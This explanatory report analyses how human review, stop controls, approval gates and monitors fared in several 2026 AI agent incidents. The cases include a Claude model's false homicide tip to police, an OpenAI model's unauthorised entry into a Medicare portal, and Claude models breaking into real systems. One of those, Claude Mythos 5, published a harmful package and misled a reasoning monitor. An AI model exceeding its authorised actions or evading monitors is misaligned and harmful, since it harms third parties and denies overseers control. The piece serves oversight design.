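An approval gate could have stopped the false homicide tip, but only if it covered form submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on this point. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal information, buy things or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A gate that covered only those forbidden actions would have let the tip through. Fortune mentions another case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website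 when it should have stopped before submitting them.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was training and evaluating entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figure and took actions OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account.

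Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released through Australia's parliament. With one later date from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the delays line up like this:

| Step, in Australian time | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Breach (June 19) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by August 12) | up to 54 days |
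| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency (September 10) | at least 29 days |
| Email to the first person reading it (September 11) | 35.5 hours |
| Reading to confirmation of the weakness (September 15) | 4 days |
| Confirmation to the agency's first questions to OpenAI (September 22) | 7 days |

Detecting the breach took less than two thirds of the time that passed before anyone at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read about it. If OpenAI had checked its test runs every day but changed nothing else, the agency would still have waited about a month. More frequent review therefore has to come with a rule about whom to tell and how soon.

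OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. The email arrived early on Thursday morning and staff found it on Friday afternoon, although a daily check should have found it within 24 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about eight days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on September 23 at the United Nations in New York, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

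A half-hourly review might have caught the agent partway through the breach, which took about an hour at most, but it could not have taken back data the agent had already retrieved. A review would still have been useful because the weakness in the portal went unreported for 83 days, during which someone with worse intentions could also have found it.

A review triggered by an event might have done better. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian institution. Software that paused the run after that attempt and alerted a person would have given them a chance to step in before the breach. Nobody has published the time between the two attempts. It may have been only minutes, but the agent could have stayed paused until the person responded.

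### Runs that lasted all day

More frequent human review would probably have helped most in four incidents from Anthropic's security tests. The company told Claude models to break into fictional targets in what it said was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open, and the models got into real systems. Anthropic reports that each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A review every 30 minutes would have given a person about 20 chances to stop even the shortest run.

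According to Virtualization Review (2026), the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic identified all three on July 24, a day after it paused its security tests and started looking. The evidence had been in the records all along, but nobody had used the earlier chances to find it.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of an agent's work. That search left out a set of runs that also had internet access, including a January run in which a fourth incident occurred. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. With a reliable record of which tests could reach the internet, the first search would have included the January run.

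Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one per minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no further incidents of similar severity, but Anthropic was looking for break-ins and didn't find the false police tip until September 28.

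The stop controls were also poor. In the January incident, the model tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and went on to break into other systems. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The public repository that hosted the package limited the damage by removing it after about 90 minutes, months before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. The run ended because its session timed out, while the model was preparing another package.

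Faster checking would not necessarily have caught that run, because a monitor that can't detect an error will miss it however often it runs. Anthropic later tested several of its monitors on the recorded incidents. One type, which reads an agent's written reasoning after the fact, caught the other cases but missed the Mythos 5 run because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

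### Which remedy fits which case

The table below sorts the cases by what would have helped. These judgments are inferences from the published accounts, except where Anthropic tested its own monitors.

| Case | More frequent review | Working stop control | Approval gate | Rate limit | Better logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenClaw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
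| PocketOS | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Police tip | Only to withdraw it sooner | No | Yes, if it covers forms | No | No |
| Medicare portal | Only to warn the agency sooner | Yes, with an alarm | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Claude security tests | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the problem | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, for the January run |

The approval gate has a yes in every row, but this overstates its value because hindsight makes it easy to tell which action needed approval. For the gate to work, someone would have had to list public web forms as sensitive in advance, and the reviewer would have had to refuse the request. Testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts refused only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. A gate for deletions is likely to do better than that if deletions are rare enough for each request to stand out.

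Records of the agents' work usually existed, so better logs would have helped in only one row of the table. Nobody read the logs of the police tip and the Medicare breach for weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss a single bad case, as with the prescriptions in Utah.

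In three of the six rows, more frequent review would not have reduced the harm. In two others, it would only have shortened the aftermath.

### What these cases leave out

Seven incidents are far too few to give an average detection time, and they became public in unusual ways. Lemkin, Yue and Crane had obvious losses and posted about them. The slower cases became known because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records after serious incidents. OpenAI began its search after its agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Companies that never search have no detection times to report, and errors that nobody has found yet are missing, so typical detection times could be longer than these.

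Incident reports are also biased in the other direction, because nobody writes an article when a reviewer catches a bad command or a database agent's owner undoes a wrong merge after ten minutes. We can therefore use these reports to learn how review fails, but not to estimate how often it works.

The companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail as a result. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Fortune. Outsiders cannot tell from either company's disclosures how many other cases it looked at and left out.

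There is also no count of all agent actions to divide by. The nearest thing is a small test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope, with effects on real people and organisations, in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs (21 percent). But the institute had switched off the model's security safeguards, deliberately given it internet access and asked it to break into something, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate for agents that book travel or clean databases. Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny and meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

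Early accounts can also be wrong. On September 10, OpenAI reported by email no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anthropic first described its security incidents as closer to operational failures, then later concluded that its models had disregarded strong evidence that they were on the real internet. Both companies had to choose between speed and accuracy, and for the agency that ran the portal, an incomplete warning in August would have been more useful than a fuller one in September.

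### What the companies changed

After Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Railway changed the command that had deleted PocketOS's data so that deletions no longer take effect immediately. These changes suit the failures because they block the dangerous action or make it reversible without requiring closer human monitoring.

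In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. It has added network restrictions and more monitoring. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. "It is better to inform, even with partial information", Kwon said. Immediate notification addresses the 29-day delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email, which more monitoring would not have shortened.

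Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic had already known about the false police tip for eight days when he spoke, and it told the police the next day. The tip didn't involve a break-in, and nine days is much shorter than OpenAI's 29, but it is a long delay for a false statement in a murder case.

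Anthropic made the most detailed changes to its review process. In its security tests, a classifier now checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't do more damage while it waits for review. The company also asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false.

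In October, after finding the police tip and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time.

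Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in the recorded incidents. But it built them after those incidents, so this is little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of errors. Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss an alert. Earlier in the year, reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some automated flags on flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

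Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI would support a reporting rule. Such a rule could shorten the time between detection and disclosure, but it wouldn't make companies notice breaches sooner unless they also had to look for them.
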